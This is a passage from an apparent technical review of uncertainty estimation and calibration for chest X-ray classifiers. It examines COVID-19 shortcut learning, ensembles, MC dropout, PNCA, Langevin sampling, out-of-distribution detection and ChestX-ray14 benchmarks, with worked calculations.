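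Adding images from the same sources makes the ratio even larger, so the measured epistemic uncertainty can fall even though none of the added images helps determine whether the source or the lungs matter.

This calculation describes an exact Bayesian average, but the methods in the COVID-19 studies usually average over fewer possibilities. Ghoshal and Tucker's runs shared their convolutional layers, and Asgharnezhad and colleagues' 30 networks shared all their features. If those features describe sharpness well and the lungs poorly, the networks' predictions will differ little.

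Dhont and colleagues' experiments show how often different networks make the same mistake. They trained four architectures on infected patients from COVIDx and uninfected patients from Valencia, and then tested them on the reverse, infected patients from Valencia and uninfected ones from COVIDx. They also did this the other way round. Each test set had 300 images per class. Their sensitivities and precisions are enough to work out roughly how many images each network got wrong, and these totals limit how often the four can have given conflicting answers:

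| Test images | Label of that source in training | Wrong, by network | Images with conflicting answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected, Valencia | Uninfected | 92–96% | at most 21% |
| Uninfected, Valencia | Infected | 95–100% | at most 10% |
| Uninfected, COVIDx | Source absent | 17–45% | at least 28% |
| Infected, COVIDx | Source absent | 20–58% | at least 38% |

For instance, the four networks recognised about 15, 24, 12 and 12 of the 300 infected patients from Valencia. Even if no two networks recognised the same patient, they recognised only 63 in total, so a vote among them would have been unanimous and wrong for at least 237 patients, or about four in five.

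The networks disagreed much more often on images from sources absent from training. Dhont and colleagues report only diagnoses, not probabilities, so the networks' confidence is unknown. Still, the pattern suggests that disagreement can reveal an unfamiliar source but is much less useful when images resemble a training source that had the opposite label.

An experiment with handwritten digits supports the same distinction. Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, sorted the digits 1 to 9 into three classes and coloured every training image by class, so that colour gave the answer away. They then tested ensembles of three networks on uncoloured zeros, a digit absent from training. The networks gave confident answers that contradicted each other, and mutual information was close to its maximum. Mutual information varied much more when the training images were not coloured,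 so in this case the shortcut made the ensemble more likely to signal that something was wrong.

The result depended on the cue, however. When a single coloured pixel marked every training image, the networks began to agree again later in training. Wimmer and colleagues also point out that the networks do not conflict if they all settle on the same shortcut. The uncoloured zeros had no cue, so each network had to use something else. But an X-ray always has some sharpness and contrast. If a new hospital's images are about as sharp as the infected ones in training, the networks can agree on COVID-19 for nearly all of its patients.

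### How confident a calibrated network can be

Zhang and colleagues report AUCs but no confidence levels. An AUC still says something about how confident a well-calibrated network could be. Assume that half of the patients are infected, and that the network's scores for infected and uninfected patients follow two bell curves of equal width. The distance between the curves, in units of their width, is

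$$d = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUC})$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. In a calibrated network, the log odds of COVID-19 then average $d^2/2$ for infected patients and $-d^2/2$ for uninfected ones, with a standard deviation of $d$. With an AUC of 0.78, $d$ is 1.09, so the average is only 0.60 in either direction. A confidence of 90% requires log odds of at least 2.2 in either direction, which few patients reach.

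| AUC | Accuracy | Images with confidence above 90% | Images with confidence below 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 95% | 85% | 5% |
| 0.78 | 71% | 8% | 50% |
| 0.60 | 57% | almost none | 98% |

A network that diagnoses COVID-19 as well as the Henry Ford network should therefore be unsure about most patients. The exact shares depend on the shape of the curves, but another shape gives a similar result. If 56% of infected patients had unmistakable signs and the rest looked exactly like uninfected people, the AUC would again be 0.78. The network could then be certain about 28% of all images, but its confidence on the other 72% could not exceed 69%.

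These figures also depend on how common the disease is. Only 7% of the Henry Ford test images came from infected patients, so a calibrated network could be more than 90% confident that a typical patient there was uninfected. Most of that confidence would come from the low infection rate, not the X-ray.

The COVID-19 studies that used merged public images report far more confidence than this. A calibrated network with an AUC of 0.78 would have an average entropy of about 0.56 for two equally common diagnoses. Gour and Jain's network averaged 0.0215 with three diagnoses, which allow higher entropy. *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) shows what can lie behind such confidence. One published network correctly classified a COVIDx image as COVID-19 with a probability of 0.938, but the saliency map emphasised bones and soft tissue rather than the hazy patches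 typical of the disease. That network and two others did much worse on images from one hospital trust.

Screening can be even harder than the Henry Ford test. In *COVID-19 screening in low resource settings using artificial intelligence*, a commercial X-ray program had an AUC of 0.60 among 3,231 participants, of whom 168 were infected. A radiologist classed 65% of the readable images of infected people as normal. According to the table above, a calibrated program with this AUC should almost never make a confident prediction.

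### Calibration at a second hospital

No COVID-19 study appears to have applied MC dropout or an ensemble to X-rays from a second hospital and checked whether the uncertainty there matched the errors. Gour and Jain tested across two public collections but did not compare the uncertainty of right and wrong answers. *Distance-based detection of out-of-distribution silent failures for Covid-19 lung lesion segmentation* (2022) examined uncertainty on images from other datasets, but these were CT scans in which a network outlined the damaged areas.

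In the closest X-ray study, *Externally Validated Deep Learning Analysis of Chest Radiographs*, Masoomi, Al-Kandari and colleagues (2026) trained one ResNet-50 on four merged public collections to distinguish normal lungs, COVID-19 and other viral pneumonia. They tested it on 320 X-rays from Adan Hospital in Kuwait and its affiliated clinics. Accuracy fell from 96.8% on public images to 93.7% on the Kuwaiti ones, where they describe the calibration as acceptable. They used the ordinary softmax probabilities of a single network, so the study does not show whether disagreement between networks would have flagged the 20 or so mistakes in Kuwait.

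An accuracy of 93.7% is far above what Cochrane found for human readers, and patient selection may explain part of the difference. The hospital's cases counted as normal only if the radiology report had no findings, so the normal group left out people with other lung problems. Masoomi and colleagues also excluded unclear diagnoses and mixed infections. They acknowledge circularity, because some of the viral pneumonia labels were based partly on the X-ray itself.

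Their calibration figures for the public images cannot be right either. They report Brier scores of 0.0004, 0.0007 and 0.0008 for the three classes, which add up to 0.0019. An accuracy of 96.8% on 847 images means 27 mistakes. For each mistake, the squared errors over the three classes add up to at least 0.5. The sum is exactly 0.5 when the network splits its probability equally between the right class and the wrong one. The three scores must therefore add up to at least $27 \times 0.5 / 847 = 0.016$, about eight times the reported total.

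There is better evidence about confidence at a second hospital for other chest findings. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (Zhang, Lam and colleagues, 2026) trained two networks on Stanford X-rays to recognise a collapsed lung and fluid around the lungs, then tested them on images from the Boston hospital whose normal X-rays were used to train the shortcut detectives. The AUCs fell by 7 to 13 points, and the average confidence in wrong answers was between 0.70 and 0.83. The team then applied temperature scaling, choosing the temperature on 202 Stanford images. The networks had been slightly underconfident on those images, so the correction made them more confident everywhere. In Boston, the average confidence in wrong answers rose by 3 to 4 points in all four combinations of network and finding.

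## Confidence on unfamiliar images

The networks tested in Boston were overconfident about X-rays that a radiologist would find ordinary. Many studies of unfamiliar images use a cruder test, in which they give a network an image it could not possibly diagnose, such as a photograph of a cat. Researchers call recognising such inputs out-of-distribution detection. They usually score it with an AUROC, here the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A method can score well on cat photographs and still give no warning about X-rays from another scanner.

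### Why confidence can rise far from the training data

Many image classifiers, including ResNet and DenseNet, use ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Consider a tiny network of this kind that takes a single number $x$ from each image. In all its training images, $x$ is between 0 and 1. Its two units compute $h_1 = \max(0, x)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, x - 1)$, and the COVID-19 score minus the normal score is

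$$z = 4h_1 - 3h_2 - 2, \qquad p(\text{COVID-19}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The second unit outputs zero for every training image, so the training data do not constrain its weight of $-3$. A network with a weight of $-5$ instead would fit those images exactly as well.

| $x$ | Network with weight −3 | Network with weight −5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0 (training range) | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
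| 0.5 (training range) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 (training range) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.99998 | 0.0009 | 0.50 |

Neither network is more than 88% confident about any training image, but at $x = 10$ both are almost certain, and they give opposite diagnoses. Averaging their predictions gives a probability near 50%, which shows that the diagnosis is uncertain. If the second network had a weight of $-2$, both would be almost certain of COVID-19, and the average would not show this uncertainty.

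*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that large ReLU networks, too, almost always give high confidence far from their training data. If you multiply an image by larger and larger numbers, each unit eventually stays on or stays off, after which every class score changes at a constant rate. The class whose score rises fastest ends up with a probability near 1. The exception is a tie, as in the first row of the table, where both units are off and the scores stop changing.

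*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out, however, that pixel values have a maximum, so no real image can be infinitely far away. A photograph of a cat has brightness values in the same range as an X-ray. The theorem therefore explains why high confidence on strange images is possible, but it doesn't predict how confident a network will be about the photograph.

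Hein and colleagues also proposed a training objective that lowers confidence on images far from the training data, with little effect on the error rate on the original task. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to the network that is guaranteed to dominate the real classes far from the training data.

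Bayesian methods rely on disagreement like that in the table, but it doesn't always appear. In *Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis*, Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente (2026) cite large evaluations in which networks trained with variational inference were often overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. They attribute this to the approximation of the posterior, not to Bayesian averaging itself. They also cite evidence that MC dropout tends to give about the same uncertainty for all inputs, which conflicts with Gal and Ghahramani's demonstration that uncertainty grows as inputs get further from the training data.

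### Neighbours, cats and shoulders

Mallick, Dwivedi and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Neighbourhood Component Analysis*, argued that Bayesian networks and deep ensembles become overconfident on unfamiliar images when they have little training data. They had 275 X-rays of COVID-19 and 76 others, from a version of the GitHub collection on Kaggle. Their alternative, PNCA, diagnoses an X-ray by comparing it with the training images:

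1. Run each image through a pretrained ResNet-50 and then through a final layer with several different sets of weights. Each image becomes a cloud of points in feature space, one for each set of weights.
2. Measure the similarity of two images by pairing every point in one cloud with every point in the other and averaging $e^{-\lVert z - z' \rVert^2}$, where $z$ and $z'$ are the two points.
3. Add up the new image's similarity to the training images with COVID-19, and divide by its similarity to all the training images. The result is the probability of COVID-19.

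With $K_{ij}$ for the average similarity of images $i$ and $j$, the prediction for image $i$ is

$$p_i(\text{COVID-19}) = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{COVID-19}} K_{ij}}{\sum_j K_{ij}}$$

Training adjusts the sets of weights together so that each image is most similar to others with the same diagnosis.

Confidence can fall when different sets of network weights place the same X-ray in different positions. Suppose every set places one COVID-19 training image at 1 on a line and one normal training image at −1. If two sets both place a new X-ray at 0.5, its similarities to the COVID-19 and normal images are 0.78 and 0.11, and the probability of COVID-19 is 0.88. If one set places it at 0.5 and the other at −0.5, its average similarities to the two images are equal and the probability is 0.5.

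Distance from the training images does not by itself make PNCA less confident. If both sets of weights place a strange image at 5, its similarity to either training image is tiny, but PNCA divides each similarity by the total, so the probability of COVID-19 is still above 0.99999. Deterministic uncertainty quantification avoids this problem because it does not divide by the total. PNCA is less confident about a strange image only if its sets of weights place the image in different positions.

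The cat test comes from an earlier version, *Can Your AI Differentiate Cats from Covid-19?* According to *Cats Cured of Covid*, a summary published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, PNCA classified about 1,000 of 25,000 pictures of cats and dogs (4%) as COVID-19 with high confidence, compared with about 2,500 (10%) for the same architecture with ordinary training. However, these numbers come from a withdrawn paper. Improbable Research's *Dead Salmon Spirit* (2020) quotes a 17 June note in which one of the researchers wrote that the study had been retracted and that they had not presented it at the workshop named on its first page.

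The July version replaced the cats with X-rays of shoulders and hands. PNCA again made far fewer high-confidence predictions than the other methods. It also did so when networks trained on 100 examples of handwritten digits were shown pictures of letters, but it was less accurate on ordinary digits, at 67% compared with 76% for an ensemble.

Mallick and colleagues also tested all the methods on 185 chest X-rays from a second source, 58 of which showed COVID-19. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the image counts.

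| Method | Accuracy, same source | Accuracy, second source |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 80% | 37% |
| Bayesian network | 79% | 40% |
| Deep ensemble | 79% | 38% |
| Neighbour comparison with one set of weights | 77% | 44% |
| PNCA | 82% | 37% |
| Always answering "COVID-19" | 78% | 31% |
| Always answering "not COVID-19" | 22% | 69% |

On images from the training source, no method did much better than always answering "COVID-19". On images from the second source, every method did worse than always answering "not COVID-19". Most of the training images were COVID-19 cases, and these results suggest that the networks classified most images as COVID-19. This may partly explain why they also classified images of cats as COVID-19.

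PNCA was wrong on about 117 of the 185 X-rays from the second source. It also had no advantage in caution on these images, as the Bayesian network made slightly fewer high-confidence predictions than the other methods. Mallick and colleagues counted confident predictions and plotted accuracy against confidence, but they did not directly compare the uncertainty of correct and wrong diagnoses, for instance with an error-detection AUROC. Their results therefore don't show whether a hospital could use PNCA's uncertainty estimates to find its wrong diagnoses.

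### Langevin dynamics

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) is another way to collect many sets of weights. Ordinary training moves the weights towards a better fit and stops. SGLD adds random noise to every step, so that the weights keep wandering among settings that fit the data well:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\epsilon}{2}\Bigl(\nabla \log p(w_t) + \frac{N}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla \log p(y_i \mid x_i, w_t)\Bigr) + \eta_t, \qquad \eta_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \epsilon)$$

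Here $\epsilon$ is the step size, $N$ the number of training images, $n$ the number in the current batch and $\eta_t$ the noise. The first gradient comes from the prior and the second from the images.

The noise has to be scaled to the step size. Suppose the posterior of a single weight is a standard bell curve, the weight is now at 2, and the step size $\epsilon$ is 0.0001. The gradient moves the weight by only 0.0001 per step, while the noise moves it by about 0.01 in a random direction. But the gradient always pulls towards the centre and the random moves partly cancel, so over 10,000 steps the two have effects of similar size. With small steps and enough time, the weights visit each region roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. In a network with millions of weights, a single run usually explores only the area around one solution. If that solution relies on a shortcut, most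 of the collected networks will too.

*Evaluating deep learning predictions for COVID-19 from X-ray images* (Hernández and López-Córtes, 2023) compares four architectures trained with SGLD against the same architectures after ordinary training. In this comparison, SGLD reduced overconfidence and kept the accuracy of the best-performing networks.

Their measure, the leave-one-out predictive density, is the probability that a network would give to the correct label of an image if that image had not been in the training set. Retraining once per image would take too long, so the standard estimate reuses the $T$ sets of weights:

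$$p(y_i \mid x_i, D_{-i}) \approx \Bigl(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{1}{p(y_i \mid x_i, w_t)}\Bigr)^{-1}$$

If four sets of weights give the correct label probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.70 but the leave-one-out estimate is 0.30. The poor prediction counts for much more there because weights that fit this image badly would have been more plausible if the image had not been in the training data.

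This test is stricter than measuring the fit to the training images, and it penalises confident mistakes. But it estimates performance on new images from the same sources as the training set, so it cannot show how the networks would behave at another hospital.

### Strange pictures and ordinary images from elsewhere

Staff are unlikely to submit a photo of a cat to X-ray software, and a simple filter could reject one. X-rays from another scanner or hospital are much more common and much harder to notice, and most uncertainty scores are less likely to flag them.

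Xu, Wang and Fan (2026), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation under Distribution Shift via Difference Reconstruction*, trained networks to detect glaucoma, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. They measured how well each uncertainty score distinguished the test images from two other sets of retinal photographs, a set of skin photographs, and CIFAR-10.

| Detection AUROC | Retina (PAPILA) | Retina (ACRIMA) | Skin | CIFAR-10 |
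|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| MC dropout | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Bayesian network | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Difference reconstruction | 0.87 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Softmax entropy identified everyday photographs as unfamiliar fairly well, but it was usually lower on the PAPILA retinas than on familiar ones. MC dropout showed the same trend at a higher level. Band and colleagues had seen a similar problem with MC dropout on the Indian retinal photographs. A method's good score on cats or CIFAR-10 is therefore poor evidence that it will recognise unfamiliar images from a new hospital.

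The best method trains two decoders, networks that rebuild the image from the classifier's internal features at two different depths. Its uncertainty estimate is the difference between the two rebuilt images, which is small for familiar images, rather than the spread of predictions. The test shows only that the method can recognise images from another collection, and the classifier may have diagnosed many of those images correctly.

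### Detecting a new scanner is different from detecting mistakes

Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, tested this distinction on fetal ultrasound images. They trained 160 classifiers, one for each combination of eight uncertainty methods, four tasks and five random starts. The main task was to recognise which of four standard views an image shows (abdomen, brain, femur or thorax). The other three were to predict the scanner model, the type of image and the mother's body mass index group, which were stored with each image. The methods included softmax entropy, MC dropout, an ensemble and deterministic uncertainty quantification.

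The team then used each classifier's uncertainty to detect two kinds of unfamiliar image. The first kind showed the same four views but came from another site or from less advanced scanners in Africa. The second kind showed other views of the fetus.

| Unfamiliar images | Task whose classifiers detected them best |
|---|---|
| Same views, another site | Scanner model |
| Same views, African sites with less advanced scanners | Scanner model |
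| Other views, same source as training | Fetal view |
| Other views, another site | Scanner model, slightly ahead of fetal view |

The choice of classification task affected nearly every uncertainty method. A classifier that learns to tell scanners apart is sensitive to texture and noise, so images from a new scanner differ in the features it uses. A classifier that learns to tell views apart is sensitive to anatomy instead.

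To test referral, the researchers removed the most uncertain images and measured how accurately the view classifiers handled the rest. Uncertainty from the view classifiers generally gave better results than uncertainty from the scanner classifiers, even though the scanner classifiers were better at detecting the new scanners. An image from an unfamiliar machine can still be easy to classify, and referring it wastes a doctor's time. Wong and colleagues recommend choosing a method by its detection scores if it will monitor for changes in a hospital's images, and by accuracy after referral if it will decide which patients a doctor should see.

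This distinction should apply to chest X-rays, where sharpness and contrast also depend on the machine. The ranking of methods may not carry over, partly because the study's ensemble was a single network with several output layers, which can disagree less than separately trained networks do. A COVID-19 network trained on merged public collections has partly learned to recognise where images came from, as the scanner classifiers did, so its uncertainty might rise on images from a new machine without being a good guide to its mistakes.

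### What improves calibration after a shift

In the largest recent comparison, *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks and tested them on images that differed from the training images in realistic ways. For the chest X-ray task, they trained models to tell normal X-rays from abnormal ones on 129,732 CheXpert images from Stanford, then tested them on 25,000 MIMIC-CXR images from a Boston hospital. The two collections differed in their scanners, patients and share of abnormal images.

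Several things helped across the tasks:

- **Ensembles.** Averaging three models improved calibration on both familiar and shifted images, whatever the other choices.
- **Foundation models.** Networks that started from weights trained on very large general or medical image collections were better calibrated than networks trained from scratch.
- **Unrelated pictures in the calibration step.** Temperature scaling worked better on shifted images when the researchers added photographs of textures, about one for every ten ordinary validation images, and gave each texture equal probabilities for all classes as its label.

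Any confident prediction on a texture image is wrong by definition, so including textures raises the fitted temperature and makes all predictions less confident. This helped single models but often made ensembles worse. Ensembles did better when each member was scaled separately, without textures, before averaging. Scaling after averaging gave better calibration on familiar images but worse on shifted ones.

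In several tasks, including chest X-rays, the methods that did best on shifted images often did worse on familiar ones. A hospital that calibrates on its own patients may therefore not choose the method that works best elsewhere. More complicated methods designed for shifted images had no consistent advantage. One of them, which adjusts the temperature according to how unusual an image is, hardly changed the chest X-ray results.

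Roschewitz and colleagues did not compare Bayesian networks or MC dropout, so their results support only ensembles among the methods in the COVID-19 studies. They also measured how well confidence matches accuracy overall, not how easily a radiologist could find the mistakes.

Temperature scaling also cannot correct for a change in how common the disease is. Mallick and colleagues' data had 3.6 infected patients for every uninfected one at the first source and 0.46 at the second. If the disease looked the same at both, the odds of COVID-19 for a given X-ray should be about eight times lower at the second source, so a 90% probability would become 53%. Dividing the scores by a temperature moves every probability towards 50% or away from it, whereas correcting for the lower infection rate reduces them all and requires an estimate of the local rate.

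### Confidence and mistakes at Stanford and in Hanoi

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (November 2026), Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria directly tested whether a model's confidence can be used to find its mistakes on X-rays from new hospitals. They trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of small patches) on ChestX-ray14. They then tested both models for up to 12 findings, such as fluid in the lungs, on X-rays from the same US hospital as the training data, from Stanford and from two hospitals in Hanoi.

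The networks still ranked patients well at the new hospitals. On the findings that the original and new hospitals had in common, the DenseNet's average AUC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford and rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi. But the thresholds for reporting a finding did not transfer. At Stanford, the DenseNet's sensitivity for fluid in the lungs fell from 42% to 0.8% (one of 121 cases), although its AUC for that finding was 0.83.

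The researchers then tested how well confidence, measured as the distance between a network's score and its threshold, separated correct from false reports of a finding. The error-detection AUROC was between 0.61 and 0.69 across both networks and all sites, including 0.65 for the DenseNet at the training hospital. Confidence was therefore a weak signal even there, and the move to a new hospital did not make it much worse. In Hanoi, 57% of the DenseNet's reported findings were false. Keeping only the more confident half reduced this to 42%.

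Adding a measure of how far the pixels highlighted by saliency maps lay within the chest never raised the AUROC by more than 0.011, and it worsened the DenseNet's error detection in Hanoi. Chapagai and colleagues recommend adjusting the thresholds on a local sample before use. They did not test MC dropout or ensembles, which might rank the mistakes better than a single network's confidence.

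## The same methods on large chest X-ray collections for other diseases

Most COVID-19 studies tested their uncertainty scores on a few hundred images with only a small number of model errors, and their COVID-19 patients often came from a different source than the other patients. ChestX-ray14 avoids both problems, with 112,120 frontal X-rays of 30,805 patients from one US institution. The images are labeled for 14 findings, such as pneumonia, pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and effusion (fluid around the lungs). *Enhancing Multi-Label Thoracic Disease Diagnosis with Deep Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification* (Laksara and Thayasivam, 2025) uses this dataset to compare MC dropout with a deep ensemble.

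### Fourteen yes-or-no questions about each image

A COVID-19 network usually picks one diagnosis, and softmax makes its probabilities add up to 1. An X-ray in ChestX-ray14 can show several findings at once, or none. The network therefore turns each finding's score $z_k$ into a separate probability with the sigmoid function:

$$p_k = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z_k}}$$

Each finding then has its own predictive entropy and mutual information, calculated as for a two-class diagnosis.

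Most findings are rare, which changes what entropy measures. *Is a CNN–Transformer Ensemble Worth It* (Seelaboyina and Khan, 2026) lists how often each finding occurs in the official test set of 25,596 images. Across all 14 findings, only 7.6% of the labels are positive, so a network that always answered "no" would be right 92.4% of the time. Suppose a network gives pneumonia a probability below 0.5 on every image. Its mistakes are then exactly the images with pneumonia, and its entropy rises with the probability of pneumonia. The error-detection AUROC therefore equals the diagnostic AUC, and the uncertainty score gives no information beyond the probability itself.

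Referral also becomes ambiguous, because a network's predictions can be certain for the heart and uncertain for the lungs. If 10% of the predictions for each of 14 findings were uncertain, independently of one another, 77% of images would have at least one uncertain prediction, and almost none would have 14. Aperstein, Tzahar and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms*, refer an image only if the predictions for all four findings they studied are uncertain. This rule would not refer an image with a confident "no" for one finding, even if the other three predictions were uncertain.

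Their results on ChestX-ray14 were poor. Rejecting 43% of cases lowered the AUC for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus) from 0.733 to 0.680, and the AUC also fell for two of the other three findings. This may be partly because the findings are rare, so rejecting high-entropy images removes many of the patients whom the network had correctly ranked as most likely to be ill. On MIMIC-CXR, the AUC rose for all four findings, but by at most about 0.005. Aperstein and colleagues report that entropy-based rejection raised the average AUC from 0.79 to 0.83, although the four values they list average 0.80.

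### Nine networks against MC dropout

Laksara and Thayasivam first added one dropout layer just before the final layer of a DenseNet-121 and used 30 runs per image. As in Ghoshal and Tucker's network, all the runs shared the same image features. Laksara and Thayasivam judged the result a failure and turned to an ensemble.

For the ensemble, they trained 14 networks with different architectures, training losses and random initializations, and kept seven versions of DenseNet-121 and two EfficientNets. They put all of a patient's images in the same set, but chose these nine networks partly by their scores on the test images, which somewhat inflates the ensemble's results.

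| | Single network | MC dropout | Ensemble of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average AUC | 0.847 | 0.836 | 0.856 |
| Average F1 score | 0.371 | 0.371 | 0.386 |
| Negative log-likelihood | not reported | 0.253 | 0.192 |
| Brier score | not reported | 0.063 | 0.048 |
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | not reported | 0.759 | 0.073 |

Their main argument against MC dropout is its ECE of 0.759, which cannot be right. In any group of predictions, the squared gap between average confidence and average outcome is no larger than the group's Brier score, so the ECE cannot exceed the square root of the overall Brier score, here $\sqrt{0.063} = 0.25$. A value near 0.76 could come from comparing the probability of a finding with the share of correct answers. For example, a network that gives hernia a probability of 0.05 and correctly answers "no" would then show a gap of 0.95.

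The other two calibration measures still favour the ensemble, but without the same figures for the single network, it is unclear whether dropout worsened calibration or the ensemble improved it.

The gain in AUC is also small. The ensemble beat its best member by 0.0045 on a test set of about 616 patients (2% of the total). Seelaboyina and Khan tested on 2,797 patients, and their 95% interval for a similar comparison extended 0.003 in either direction. For the smaller set, that margin would probably be about 0.006, which is larger than the gain. Some findings are also rare in the smaller set. At the rate in the official test set, about eight of its images would show a hernia, the finding with the highest AUC (0.994).

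Counting images instead of patients would overstate the evidence further, because one patient can have up to 184 X-rays. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) reports that a trial run with random labels gave confidence intervals that were too narrow when images of the same patient were strongly related.

### Where the "irreducible" uncertainty came from

The ensemble's total uncertainty averaged 0.331, of which 0.307 was aleatoric and 0.024 epistemic. Laksara and Thayasivam concluded that noise in the images and labels now limits accuracy, so cleaner labels would help more than better architectures.

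Their own figures show that the aleatoric part is too large. The negative log-likelihood is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the ensemble gave to the correct label. On a large test set, no model can get it below the real noise, which is the average entropy of the true probabilities. The ensemble reached 0.192, so the real noise is at most about that much. At least 0.115 of the 0.307 reported as aleatoric, more than a third, must come from the networks being too unsure.

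For pneumonia, an average entropy of 0.278 requires an average predicted probability of at least 8%, but only about 2% of images in the official test set have pneumonia. The training loss is a likely cause of this gap. Six of the nine networks used focal loss, which gives less weight to cases that are already easy, so moving a probability from 8% down to 2% lowers the loss very little.

The study also reports that findings with more aleatoric uncertainty have lower AUCs, and presents this as evidence that those findings are ambiguous on an X-ray. Across the 14 findings, aleatoric uncertainty has a rank correlation of −0.61 with AUC, but a stronger correlation, 0.87, with how common a finding is in the official test set. Effusion has high uncertainty (0.42) and a high AUC (0.91) because it is common and fairly easy to see. Pneumonia has lower uncertainty (0.25) and nearly the worst AUC (0.72).

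### Labels from reports

Software extracted the ChestX-ray14 labels from radiologists' reports, with about 90% accuracy according to Laksara and Thayasivam. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the extraction often turned doubtful findings into a yes or no. CheXpert, the Stanford collection, instead keeps a separate "uncertain" label.

Errors in the labels distort calibration. If the software misses a share $a$ of real findings and invents a finding in a share $b$ of images without it, a true probability $p$ becomes a share of positive labels

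$$q = b + (1 - a - b)\,p$$

With $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.01$, patients who have a 90% chance of a finding get a positive label only 72% of the time. A network that correctly gives them 0.90 would seem overconfident, and recalibrating it to the labels would make its probabilities wrong. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) confirms that recalibrating to annotators' labels can worsen calibration against the truth. Correcting for the label noise requires estimating it, and *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) finds no reliable way to do so for collections as unbalanced as ChestX-ray14.

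Wrong labels also make an uncertainty score look worse at finding mistakes. If a network is wrong on 10% of images and always has higher uncertainty on those, its error-detection AUROC is 1. If 5% of the labels are wrong at random, many confident, correct predictions count as mistakes, and the measured AUROC falls to 0.84.

The choice of labels can even change which network performs best. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026) had radiologists label 650 X-rays from Cambridge without seeing the reports, and label the reports without seeing the X-rays. For some findings, the model that performed best on one set of labels did badly on the other, partly because the doctor who writes a report usually knows the patient's history.

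### Radiologists' doubt and the network's uncertainty

Radiologists often hedge with words such as "possible" or "may represent". Yang, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Learn To Be Uncertain*, asked whether a network's uncertainty matches this doubt. They compared ordinary MC dropout with Gaussian dropout, which multiplies the units by random numbers instead of switching some off. When the training data included "uncertain" labels, the networks' predictions varied more on uncertain cases at test time. The researchers expected this to prevent overconfident mistakes. Because those networks had learned from examples of radiologists' doubt, the result does not show that a network trained only on yes-or-no labels would be unsure about the same images.

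In *Benchmarking Uncertainty and its Disentanglement in multi-label Chest X-Ray Classification*, Baur, Samek and Ma (2025) tested how well 13 uncertainty methods match radiologists' doubt on MIMIC-CXR. For images with at least one "uncertain" label, they measured whether the network's uncertainty was higher for the uncertain findings than for the others. Nearly all methods had AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.62, not far above the 0.5 of random guessing, even though they reported the best of three scores for each method.

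A single radiology report is weak evidence of how ambiguous an image is, which makes it an unreliable standard of comparison. Radiologists differ widely in how they interpret hedging phrases, according to *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025). In *CheXthought* (Sharma, Long and colleagues, 2026), 501 radiologists and trainees explained aloud their readings of 50,312 Stanford X-rays. Their agreement with the original report averaged 25% for readings that did not mention the patient's history or other context, and 29% for those that did.

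### Finding mistakes with more data

Liu, Zhao and Rubin (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Chest X-Ray Image Classification using Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, compared five network designs trained on 223,414 CheXpert images. They applied SWAG, the single-network version of MultiSWAG, which lowered the average AUC for four of the five designs.

They then removed the most uncertain images, which raised the AUC for effusion in all five designs, for an enlarged heart and for consolidation in three, and for edema (fluid in the lungs) and atelectasis (partly collapsed lung tissue) in only one. The evaluation set had only 234 images, and keeping the least uncertain fifth left 47, so some of these differences are probably due to chance. Ghesu, Georgescu and colleagues reported a clearer benefit in *Quantifying and Leveraging Predictive Uncertainty for Medical Image Assessment* (2020),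 using a network that learns to output its own uncertainty. Rejecting fewer than 25% of chest X-rays raised the AUC by 8% to 0.91.

Baur and colleagues measured error detection on many more images in their benchmark. With five trained models per method, most AUROCs were between 0.70 and 0.75, and ensembles were among the best methods. As on other images, the epistemic and aleatoric scores were correlated for most methods.

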